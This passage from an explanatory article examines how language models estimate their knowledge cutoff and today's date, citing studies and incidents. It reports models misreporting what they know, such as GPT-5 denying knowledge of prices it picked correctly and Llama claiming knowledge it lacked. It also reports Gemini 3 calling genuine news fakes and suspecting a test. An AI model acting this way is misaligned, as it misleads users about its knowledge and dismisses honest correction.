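An error of that size would account for Claude Sonnet 4's answer, and perhaps Grok-4's. It is much too small to account for gpt-oss-120b's answer of September 2021, which is two years before the model's measured cutoff and nearly three before its published one. Thin coverage also can't explain why so many models gave the same month. Both gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 gave September 2021, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. That was the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Grok-3, DeepSeek V3.1, Amazon's Nova Pro and Mistral's Ministral 8B all gave October 2023, the published cutoff of GPT-4o.

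The most likely reason is that these models repeat text from their training data. The web contains many ChatGPT replies that mention a cutoff, and some developers train on the output of other companies' models. Pęzik and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is inferred from the matching dates. It is consistent with the Llama models' answers, which all gave the exact cutoff month that Meta published. A developer can teach a model its cutoff like any other fact, and the model can then state that date whether or not its knowledge extends that far.

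The system prompt is another source for the date, and it can be wrong too.

### Facts that models deny knowing

The evidence so far leaves open whether a model can tell which individual facts it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with a set of questions called FinDendro. They wanted to help economists who test a model's forecasts on past events, because such a test is invalid if the model already knows the outcomes. The models' answers also show how far we can trust an "I don't know" about a price.

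FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly statistics such as inflation, unemployment and exchange rates, 540 are month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 record whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or kept its interest rate. The researchers used statistics as first published and share prices as quoted at the time, undoing adjustments for later share splits.

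Each model first had to choose the right value from a short list. For inflation in June 2023, the options were 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. In a separate prompt, every value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value", so a single choice gave both a number and a claim about the model's knowledge.

The researchers used two controls to limit the credit for easy answers. When measuring knowledge, they excluded the 47% of numerical facts that a model could have got right just by choosing the option closest to the previous month's value. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they gave accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. A model that always chose "unchanged" would then score only a third. The controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

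That makes it possible to estimate how much of a score is luck. If a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses at the others, its accuracy *a* should be

*a* = *k* + 0.27 × (1 − *k*), so *k* = (*a* − 0.27) / 0.73

The third column of the table applies this correction to the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Known, after removing luck | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing |
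|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 14% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 12% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. When it said it did not know a fact, it still chose the right value 61% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also answered more facts correctly than they claimed to know. Llama 3.3 and the two small Qwen models claimed to know more than they did, and correcting for lucky guesses widens that gap. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of the facts, but its accuracy was not far above chance.

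The headline gap for GPT-5 is slightly overstated because the 76% refers to the 1,340 controlled facts, while the 38% refers to all 2,226. The researchers' breakdown by period implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, still well below the 67% it seems to have known.

GPT-5's denials of knowledge were more accurate for facts from after its measured cutoff than for earlier ones. After the cutoff, it denied knowing every fact, and its accuracy was 33%, close to chance. Before the cutoff, it denied knowing 46% of the facts but got 75% of those right. Its claims were still somewhat informative, since within the same period it was 18 percentage points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on those it denied knowing.

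Share prices produced the widest gaps between how often the models were right and how often they claimed to know the answer. GPT-5 chose the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. GPT-4o was right 33% of the time and almost never claimed to know the price. When asked for Intel's closing price at the end of January 2021, GPT-5 said it did not know and guessed $55.51, which was correct to the cent.

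Some of these denials may be true in the sense that the model couldn't have produced the price unaided. Recognising $55.51 among four options is easier. Qian and colleagues accept that results might differ for claims made in free text. Caution about exact prices is also appropriate when people use an assistant to look up current prices, but it makes a model less useful to someone who wants an old price with its date.

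The researchers then estimated when each model's knowledge ended and when its claims to knowledge ended. They set the end of knowledge at the last quarter for which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. Claims ended in the last quarter for which the model claimed to know facts more than half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020.

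| Model | Published cutoff | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Claimed cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | third quarter of 2024 | third quarter of 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | July 2024 | third quarter of 2024 | fourth quarter of 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | first quarter of 2023 | second quarter of 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | second quarter of 2021 | first quarter of 2023 |

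All four dates for GPT-5 fall within a few months of each other. It identified the end of its knowledge accurately but denied knowing much of what happened before then. Llama 3.3 still claimed to know facts dated up to seven quarters after the point where its accuracy fell to chance.

The length of that overrun is uncertain. In the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's last drop came in September 2023, more than two years after the cutoff measured here. Exact economic statistics are harder to remember than major news, so both tests may be right about their own subjects. The choice of facts may also contribute. Federal Reserve decisions make up a quarter of FinDendro's facts before 2021 and 6% afterwards. Llama was right about 32% of the monthly statistics, compared with 43% of all facts, so a shift towards statistics in 2021 could have lowered its accuracy without any change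 in what it knew. When the researchers moved the thresholds, Llama's gap was six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

Whether a model admits ignorance also depends on how people ask. When the options included a denial of knowledge, GPT-4o selected it for 97% of the controlled facts from after its measured cutoff. But in the experiment by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, it gave an S&P 500 level for most trading days after its published cutoff.

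### What a wrong cutoff does to answers

In March 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.4 that misstated its knowledge cutoff by more than a year. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user dmarkin reported that the model gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt as the source, and declined to "state reliably" anything later. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-5.4*, lists the cutoff as 31 August 2025.

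The user had not written that prompt. According to dmarkin, OpenAI's platform adds its own system prompt to every request, with a knowledge cutoff and the current date, before anything the developer supplies. A respondent who offered to take the matter to OpenAI's team reproduced the error and thought the platform's prompt might be responsible. Another user had obtained news from as late as June 2025 from the model without web search, so its weights contained at least some later knowledge.

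GPT-5.5 also misstated its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI lists the cutoff as 1 December 2025 in *GPT-5.5*, but users in the forum thread *Stealth Model Swap?* found that the model gave it as June 2024 in some products and August 2025 in another. When asked without web search for the latest OpenAI model it knew of, it named GPT-4o, from May 2024. When one user asked for the latest updates on the war between Russia and Ukraine, with dates, its account stopped in late June 2024, nearly a year and a half before the listed cutoff.

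The user who started the thread suspected OpenAI of secretly substituting an older model, which would also explain these answers. OpenAI staff confirmed the mismatch but could not yet say whether it came from the model's reply, requests going to a different model, or the documentation. A date left over in a standard prompt is a plausible cause, since the example prompt in the gpt-oss model card also gives June 2024.

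*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment that supports the idea that a cutoff in the prompt can hold back knowledge. The researchers asked GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, a month after its published cutoff, it correctly answered that they had met on 15 November in San Francisco. The researchers warn that the model may have guessed, because in October the press had already discussed a possible visit.

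FinDendro provides stronger evidence on a related instruction. Qian and colleagues told models to answer as they would have on a date just before each outcome became known. GPT-5 then claimed to know the outcome in 1% of cases instead of 39%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero with no loss of accuracy, while DeepSeek's rose from 37% to 46%. For most of these models, a date in the prompt changed what they claimed to know, but their knowledge still affected which value they chose from a list. In open-ended replies like the one about Ukraine, the model can also end its account early and leave out later events altogether.

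A model that places its own cutoff too early can give a less accurate share price. Suppose someone asks GPT-5.4 in December 2026 for a current share price, and the model has no live source. If it gives a price from June 2024 instead of August 2025, the typical error for a share with 30% annual volatility rises from 35% to 47%. It could instead give the August 2025 price but label it June 2024, which would mislead anyone looking up what had happened since.

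A stated cutoff that is too late makes invented figures more likely. Someone who trusts Llama 3.3's stated cutoff of December 2023 would expect it to give the correct inflation rate for mid-2022. In Qian and colleagues' test, the model's responses still indicated knowledge of such figures for that period, but its answers were no better than guesses.

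## What year does a model think it is?

Even with a correct cutoff date, a model needs today's date to determine how old a share price from its training data is. It has no clock, so unless the conversation supplies the date, any estimate of today's date has to come from training.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University checked which verb tense a model uses for each year and asked it what year it was. In the two assistants they studied most closely, both methods gave a year close to the training cutoff. But when the researchers tried to change the year, they could rarely change the result of both methods.

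### The year implied by verb tense

Someone writing in 2023 uses the past tense for 2019 and the future tense for 2030. A model that learns to predict such writing also learns which tense tends to go with which year. The researchers gave each model the opening "In [year] there" and recorded the probabilities of five possible next words. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The tense-based year is the first year for which

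P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

The made-up probabilities below show how this works.

| Opening | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| In 2022 there | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| In 2023 there | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| In 2024 there | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The past tense is more likely for 2022 but not for 2023, so this model's tense-based year is 2023. Each row adds up to less than 1 because other words can follow. In the real tests, the five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average.

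The main test used 13 base models, which have been trained on general text (pre-training) but have had no post-training. Four gave the year of their training cutoff, seven were off by one year and two were off by two years, nearly always too early. These errors average about ten months, as mentioned in the previous section. The Wikipedia method of Cheng and colleagues missed the same 13 cutoffs by an average of 2.7 years, but that method looks for the version of an article that a model knows best, not the newest one.

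Including a month in the opening reduced the average error, but only to nine months. More than half of the total error came from one model, OLMo 2 7B, whose result was January 2029, five years after its cutoff. The other twelve models were off by less than five months on average.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of it. The year implied by these counts rose from 2020 in the first stage of pre-training to 2024 in the second. This probably explains why the implied year of the two OLMo 2 models also rose between those stages, as described in the previous section.

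A model whose use of tense implies a recent year may still give outdated facts. The researchers asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, and compared the answers with what was true around the 2023 cutoff. The base versions gave an up-to-date answer to 4% of prompts, a real but older one to 81%, and an invented one to 15%. After post-training, the models mostly declined to answer.

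The tense also seems to depend on whether the opening gives a year in digits. When the opening instead named an event, such as the Milan and Cortina Winter Olympics (held in 2026), the OLMo 2 models favored the past tense even though the event came after their cutoff.

### The year a model names

The second measure was the average of a model's most probable answer to each of ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The base models got similar prompts written as unfinished sentences, because they had not yet been trained to answer questions.

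The base version of OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model, gave answers that averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After fine-tuning on example answers, the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 every time, with an average probability of 60%. The 7-billion-parameter version also settled on 2023. The researchers worked to find ten prompts that these models would answer with a year, so everyday questions might produce less agreement.

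In the fine-tuning data, 2023 was also the most common year. To test whether those mentions mattered, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model again after removing every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. This model consistently named 2021, with a probability of 19%, while a comparison model fine-tuned on the full data named 2023 with a probability of 47.5%. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to produce a consistent answer, but the years in the data affected which year the model named and how much probability it gave that year.

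The researchers then fine-tuned eight more models, each on data in which they had added a fixed amount, from −35 to +200, to every four-digit number. Seven named exactly the shifted year, including the model with 200 years added, which said it was 2223. The eighth said 2030 instead of 2029.

A developer who reuses old example conversations could therefore teach a new model an old date. The result also makes it more plausible that some models learned their wrong cutoff dates from other assistants' replies, although this experiment changed the current year, not the cutoff.

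### Two different mechanisms

The researchers also changed OLMo 2 7B's activations while it was running. For the tense test, they ran the model on two openings with different years, such as 1960 and 2040. They looked for one direction in the activations that represented the year, and copied the value along that direction from the 2040 run into the 1960 run. If they had found the right direction, the model would continue "In 1960 there" as if the year were 2040.

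They found such a direction at the year's last token, in layers 4 to 22 of the model's 32. Copying along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the ones where the tense didn't need to change. In the early layers, copying from a sum containing a number such as 1789 also changed the tense, so at that point the model seems to treat any number that looks like a year as a year.

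To study the year a model names, researchers switched off small parts of its computation and measured how much its answer changed. In the tense test, the largest early effects came from switching off computation at the year itself. With direct questions, the first word of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. The important layers also differed between "What is the current year?" and "Date today:".

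The researchers concluded that no consistent mechanism produces the year a model states. They had stronger evidence that a separate, stable mechanism determines the tense, because they could control the tense through it. Their failure to find a mechanism for the stated year is weaker evidence, since models tend to rely heavily on the first token of any prompt, which could hide other effects.

### Attempts to change the year

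Van Adrichem and colleagues first tried to change the year through the system prompt. They gave OLMo 2 1B the sentence "The current year is", completed with each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. A version that had seen a similar system prompt during fine-tuning named the right year 94.6% of the time. A version without that training did so 50.7% of the time, so much of the success came from training the model to use the prompt.

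The year implied by the model's choice of tense matched the year in the prompt for only 1.7% of the target years, or about six of the 351. It always fell between 2019 and 2030. When the prompt gave the year as 2058, the model answered 2058 if asked for the year, but it began to favor the present or future tense over the past at 2030.

Other models varied much more. The table shows how often each measure exactly matched the year in the system prompt.

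| Model | Stated year | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 1.7% result therefore overstates how little prompts generally affect the year implied by a model's verb tenses. That year followed the prompt more than half the time in the largest Qwen model, and in two of the smaller models it did so more often than the stated year. Size alone does not predict the result, since Gemma 3 27B did worse than Gemma 3 12B on both measures. Still, every model that reliably stated the right year often used tenses that fit a different year.

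The researchers compared three ways of changing OLMo 2 1B for the same eight target years, from 1988 to 2223: the system prompt, fine-tuning on the data with shifted years, and weight editing, which calculates a small change to the weights to alter chosen associations. They made one set of edits for the stated year and another for the tenses.

| Method | Stated year exactly right | Tense-based year exactly right |
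|---|---|---|
| System prompt, after training with one | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Editing the stated year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Editing the tenses | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Editing the model's tenses brought the year implied by its verb tenses within six years of every target, but the model still gave the year as 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated year left the year implied by its tenses between 2020 and 2023.

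Fine-tuning on shifted years looked more successful for some future targets. The tense-based year reached 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058. However, it only records the first year at which the present or future tense overtakes the past. The researchers also scored the tenses for every year from 1900 to 2250 by averaging

−ln P(correct tense)

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave each tense a probability of one half would score 0.69. The fine-tuned models scored 1.24 for 2041 and 1.52 for 2058, both worse than an even split, so fine-tuning had moved the crossing point without teaching the models a consistent timeline. The edits to the tenses scored between 0.00 and 0.10.

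### Telling a model to answer from an earlier date

In related research, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling models to forget everything after a chosen date would allow fair tests of forecasting on past events. They told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o that their memory ended in an earlier year, and that they should assume they had never learned anything later.

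The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time on 675 questions about facts that had changed. Their definitions moved towards the older meaning about 70% of the time on 303 words with new meanings, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010. But they switched only 19.2% of the time on 689 questions about the consequences of later events. One of these questions set a cutoff of 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. A model that ignored the pandemic should say 2020, the planned year, instead of 2021. Another asked for a prediction of Nvidia's 2023 share price from a date before ChatGPT and the boom in AI shares.

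The prompts worked better on reasoning models. With the first of two prompts, DeepSeek-R1 switched its answer on 72.3% of the questions about consequences and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8%, compared with about 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

These rates depend heavily on the questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used the same prompt but kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff. GPT-4o changed its answer 56.7% of the time, almost four times as often. On a stricter measure, which required the correct earlier answer, it scored 50.5%. Telling it to first restate its cutoff in one short sentence raised that score to 64.6%, but telling it to think step by step lowered it to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the longer reasoning brought up later events. For gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons before answering, the step-by-step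 instruction made almost no difference.

In both lines of research, the date in the prompt changes models' direct answers more easily than other behaviour that should depend on the date. Similarly, Qian and colleagues found that declaring a date changed what models claimed to know but barely affected their accuracy. These results don't show a shared cause. An assistant given today's date also has a different task, because it has to recognise what it doesn't know rather than ignore things it knows.

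### Whether the year affects answers

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not show that wrong answers in everyday use result when the year implied by a model's verb tenses stays unchanged. A model whose system prompt gives the year as 2026 could write "In 2025 there will be" and still decline to give a current share price. The researchers ran most of their experiments on models with one or seven billion parameters, and the largest model in their prompting test had 27 billion.

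Models sometimes use older facts even when they know newer ones. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models on changes of office, such as one chief executive replacing another. It kept only cases where a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. Without the date, the model gave the older name a higher probability in 4% to 10% of those cases. Adding a one-line date before the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of those errors.

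The problem can be much more common in current assistants. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that had learned about the merger. When asked which province an old address was in, with no date mentioned, 14 of these 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time.

Phan and Nguyen then put today's date in the system prompt of 12 models with reasoning switched off. Ten still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. Starting the question with "as of" and the date worked better for nearly every model they compared. When they combined the dated question with reasoning, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. They suggest that a date in the question limits what the question is about, while a date in the system prompt only gives the current date.

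These results come from one event and mostly from single runs. Some old answers are defensible, because a question that names an abolished district could be about the old map. When the questions used ward names from the new map, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually put the new province first, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

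The Vietnamese test is the best evidence here that a model can have the date and still give an outdated answer. The test does not connect this error to verb tenses. The old provinces probably appear far more often in the training data than the new ones, which alone could explain the errors. The test also differs from asking for a live price, because these models had the newer answer in their weights, while no model has today's share price there.

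The date in a system prompt can also affect answers to questions unrelated to time. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, asked nine models such questions and changed only the date, using every day of 2024. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school mathematics. No date was consistently better. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the date caused about as much variation as rewording the system prompt. A model that answers differently when the date changes has therefore not necessarily used the date correctly.

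### "Is 2027 next year?"

In January 2026, several assistants failed a question that requires knowing only the current year. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Throws Shade on Google's Gemini* (2026) traces the episode to a user who asked Google whether 2027 was next year. AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, replied that next year was 2026. A post about the mistake spread on X on 6 January.

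More than a week later, Landymore (2026) reported in the Futurism article *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* that AI Overviews was still making mistakes about the year. It now correctly gave the current year as 2026, but gave next year as 2028 and the year after that as 2027. In another reply, it gave the current year as 2025.

Asked whether next year would be 2027, the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both first answered no and then corrected themselves. Claude gave the full date, 15 January 2026, and said that next year would be 2027 before it withdrew its "no". Gemini 3, Google's leading model at the time, answered correctly, although it had trouble with the date in a separate episode.

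Claude's reply shows that a model can have the date and still get the first word wrong. One likely reason is that "no" was the correct answer in every year before 2026, including all the years covered by the model's training data. The model also produced "no" before writing out the date and the calculation. The error fits the finding that a system prompt can change the year a model names without changing other habits tied to time, but nobody measured the tense-based year of these assistants. The AI Overviews errors may have another cause, since the system summarises web pages and "2027 is two years away" would have been correct on a page from 2025.

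Google had already fixed a similar mistake. In May 2025, Android Authority (2025) found that AI Overviews answered "Is it 2025?" by saying it was 2024, even though the day and month were right. Two days later, Android Authority reported that Google Search was giving the correct year again. Seven months after that, the question about 2027 produced a new version of the error. Users shared these replies because they were wrong, so the examples don't show how often assistants make such mistakes.

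## How does a model judge when it is being used?

A model can estimate today's date even when nobody supplies it. A model is released some time after its training cutoff, and people then use it for months or years. A model that knew roughly how long these periods last could count forward from its cutoff to a sensible guess.

### Counting forward from the cutoff

Let *g* be the gap between the cutoff and the release, and *L* the time for which people use the model after that. A question asked *u* months after the release comes *g* + *u* months after the cutoff. If people use the model evenly throughout its life, *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *L* and averages *L*/2. The average time since the cutoff is therefore

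*g* + *L*/2

Most of the dates come from developers' pages. OpenAI gives GPT-5.4's cutoff as 31 August 2025, and the version name quoted by dmarkin, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, suggests a release on 5 March 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a cutoff of January 2025 and a preview release on 19 February 2026. The table uses an assumed *L* of 12 months for all three models because Anthropic promises at least a year of service for Claude Fable 5.1. Each gap starts at the end of the cutoff month.

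| Model | Published cutoff | Release | *g* | *g* + *L*/2 | Average date of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 months | 8 months | March 2027 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | March 2026 | 6 months | 12 months | September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | February 2026 | 13 months | 19 months | August 2026 |

A model that isn't told the date might guess that no time has passed since its training cutoff, that today is its release date, or that it is halfway through its period of use. The next table shows the average error of each guess in months.

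| Guess | Average error | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff date | *g* + *L*/2 | 8 | 12 | 19 |
| Release date | *L*/2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Halfway through use | *L*/4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Assuming that no time has passed is the worst of these guesses because it is wrong for every user, and by at least *g*. GPT-5.4 would do as badly by guessing too late only if it named a date about 24 months after its cutoff, half a year after the assumed end of its use. The same assumption can also give the wrong year. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have cutoffs in 2025 but were released after that year ended. For Claude Fable 5.1, the cutoff year is correct for only the first four months of use.

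The results on verb tenses and stated years in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* suggest that models nevertheless tend to make this guess.

The formula assumes even use, but use is rarely even, and Anthropic already lists Claude Fable 5.1 as a legacy model and points developers to its successor. If use fell in a straight line to zero over the 12 months, *u* would average *L*/3, and the estimate for GPT-5.4 would drop from 12 months to 10. Models that people download can stay in use much longer, and each extra year of even use adds six months to the average.

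A model's training data ends before its release, so the model can't learn its own release date from that data, but it can learn how long the gap was for earlier models. Pęzik and colleagues collected dates that imply gaps of about six months for Claude 3 Opus, under four for Claude Sonnet 4 and about eight for Cohere's Command A. Paleka and colleagues observed in mid-2025 that the gaps were getting shorter. A model that relied on that trend would have badly underestimated the 13-month gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

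Some models' knowledge ends at different dates for different subjects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the model's cutoff as March 2026 but notes that its knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. When the model card was published in September 2026, the model's knowledge was therefore five or six months out of date on some subjects and possibly nineteen or twenty months on others.

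Any error in the cutoff also carries over into the estimate. If GPT-5.4 added 12 months to June 2024, the cutoff given in the faulty system prompt, it would arrive at mid-2025, which is before its training data ended.

### Gemini 2.5 in 2025

Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Google's models, gives the models no tools by default. In the spring of 2025, several people found that Gemini 2.5 responded as if it were still 2024. One of them started *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, after the model's reasoning described dates in 2025 as far in the future and attributed them to an incorrect clock on the user's computer.

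The user then told the model that it was 3 April 2025. Its reasoning listed four explanations: the user had made a typing mistake (which it rated most likely), sincerely believed it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a computer with the wrong date. The list didn't include the possibility that the user was right. The model replied that its "internal system clock" showed 3 April 2024. It has no such clock, and it had probably copied the day and month from the user and changed the year.

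Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5, so even a model that assumed no time had passed since then should have answered 2025. Users in the thread got dates in April and May 2024 instead. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to place their own cutoff too early.

Such a mistake can disrupt work that has nothing to do with dates. Another user in the thread said they had asked for help with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network. The model kept attributing the fault to a wrong date, which could waste the user's time on a problem that did not exist.

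In a second thread, *Time craziness from the past* (2025), Gemini 2.5 gave the date as May 2024 when it was 29 March 2025. It called the real date a hypothetical future and a screenshot of the user's phone hypothetical too. One respondent advised putting the current date in the system prompt, and showed that Gemini 2.5 then gave the right date and used it to count the days left in an experiment. Another respondent had tried this two days earlier, but the model ignored the date.

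A model can also give the right date and fail to use it. Karl_Ernst (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, posted Gemini 2.5's comments on a long document. The comments gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but treated the Californian fires of January 2025 as a future event, and included a question about whether the document was a scenario set in the near future. Comparing the two dates in the reply would have shown that the fires were in the past.

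### Gemini 3 and the missing search tool

In the best-known case, Google gave Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, access to Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. The model kept giving the year as 2024. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, reproduces Karpathy's account of what followed.

Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and Google search results from 2025. The model replied that they were AI-generated fakes and called small details in the images "dead giveaways". Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off and switched it on. The model looked up the news and accepted that the year was 2025.

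BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025) quotes Gemini 3's apology, which included "My internal clock was wrong." The model's responses also expressed surprise that Nvidia was worth $4.54 trillion. A model can mistake a correct current figure for an error when it compares that figure with an old one.

The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) reports the model's explanation that its training data ended in 2024, which had convinced it that it was in the past. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model has little access to how it produced an earlier answer. Google's published cutoff for the Gemini 3 family is January 2025, almost ten months before the release. A model that allowed for even a typical gap between cutoff and release would have expected to be in use by the second half of 2025.

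Karpathy suspected that the cause was an early version of the model with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model had some reason to rely on it rather than on the user. That could explain the first wrong answer, but it explains less well why the model reported signs of forgery in genuine articles. It also can't explain later cases in which the prompt had the right date.

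### Whether to believe the user

Some caution about a date the user gives is reasonable, because people mistype, write fiction and test models with false premises. A model that accepted any date could also be led to treat a made-up event as real.

Bayes' rule shows how much this caution should matter. Suppose a model is deciding whether it is still 2024 or already 2025, and a user says it is 2025. The odds are the probability that it is 2025 divided by the probability that it is 2024. The claim changes them as follows:

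odds after = odds before × P(claim if it is 2025) / P(claim if it is 2024)

If 98% of users who mention the year would say 2025 when it is 2025, and 2% would say 2025 when it is still 2024, then a user's claim that it is 2025 multiplies the odds of 2025 over 2024 by 49. These percentages are made up, but the result depends much more on the odds the model started with.

| Probability of 2025 before the claim | Probability after the claim |
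|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 95% | 99.9% |

A model that starts out almost certain that it is 2024 will doubt an honest user who tells it the date, though with a sensible starting estimate and the same distrust of users it would accept the date at once. Gemini 3 should have started near the bottom of the table, because nobody could have used the finished model in 2024, and even its testers worked after the cutoff.

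The same estimate of the date helps a model judge what users tell it. For Gemini 3, a user's claim that it is November 2025 is plausible. A claim that it is 2023 must be wrong, since the training data contain later material, and a claim that it is 2045 needs more support than the user's word. The model can also accept that it is 2025 and remain unsure about the user's other claims, such as those about a particular article.

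When someone wants a current figure, wrongly accepting a date usually does little harm. A model that accepts a date a few months ahead of the real one still has no current share price and should still say so. But a model that rejects the true date may present a share price from 2024 as today's.

### Real news mistaken for a test

More evidence should eventually overcome a bad starting estimate. In the example above, two independent claims would raise the probability from 1% to 96%. Gemini 3 instead rejected one article after another, plausibly because it suspected it was being tested.

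A realistic test that simulates 2025 would include the same headlines, images and dates that a user could supply in the real 2025. If a model considers this evidence equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and the odds that it is in a test stay the same however many articles the user adds. More detailed evidence can even make the model more confident that it is in a test, if it takes the detail as a sign of careful fabrication.

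*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an example of this kind of reasoning. It covers a February 2026 test in which Gemini 3 Pro answered questions about current affairs with search available. When first asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning it had described the search results, which had 2026 dates and referred to a second Trump term, as resembling "alternate reality or satire".

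When asked which language models were the most advanced, the model classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in its reasoning as fictional future models, though both existed. After a question about the vice president hosting a radio and video show, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it was being tested. It took the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the user wanted predictions or whether the system clock was wrong.

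The model therefore took the correct date as evidence that the date was false. In Karpathy's conversation, search results ended the dispute, but here the model doubted its own search results. A live source is of limited use to a model that treats anything newer than its training data as invented.

The author found that Gemini 3 nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending extra time and tokens on these hypotheses. A commenter often saw similar reasoning. The author had already noticed the problem and chose the questions to look for it, so the post can't show how common it is. But the behaviour appeared on the first question, which suggests it wasn't rare.

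The model had some reason to suspect a test, because developers do test models on invented situations with false dates. But it was wrong to infer that it was still 2024, because every test of a finished model takes place after its training data end. A model that suspects a test can still conclude that time has passed and that the prices and officeholders it remembers may be out of date.

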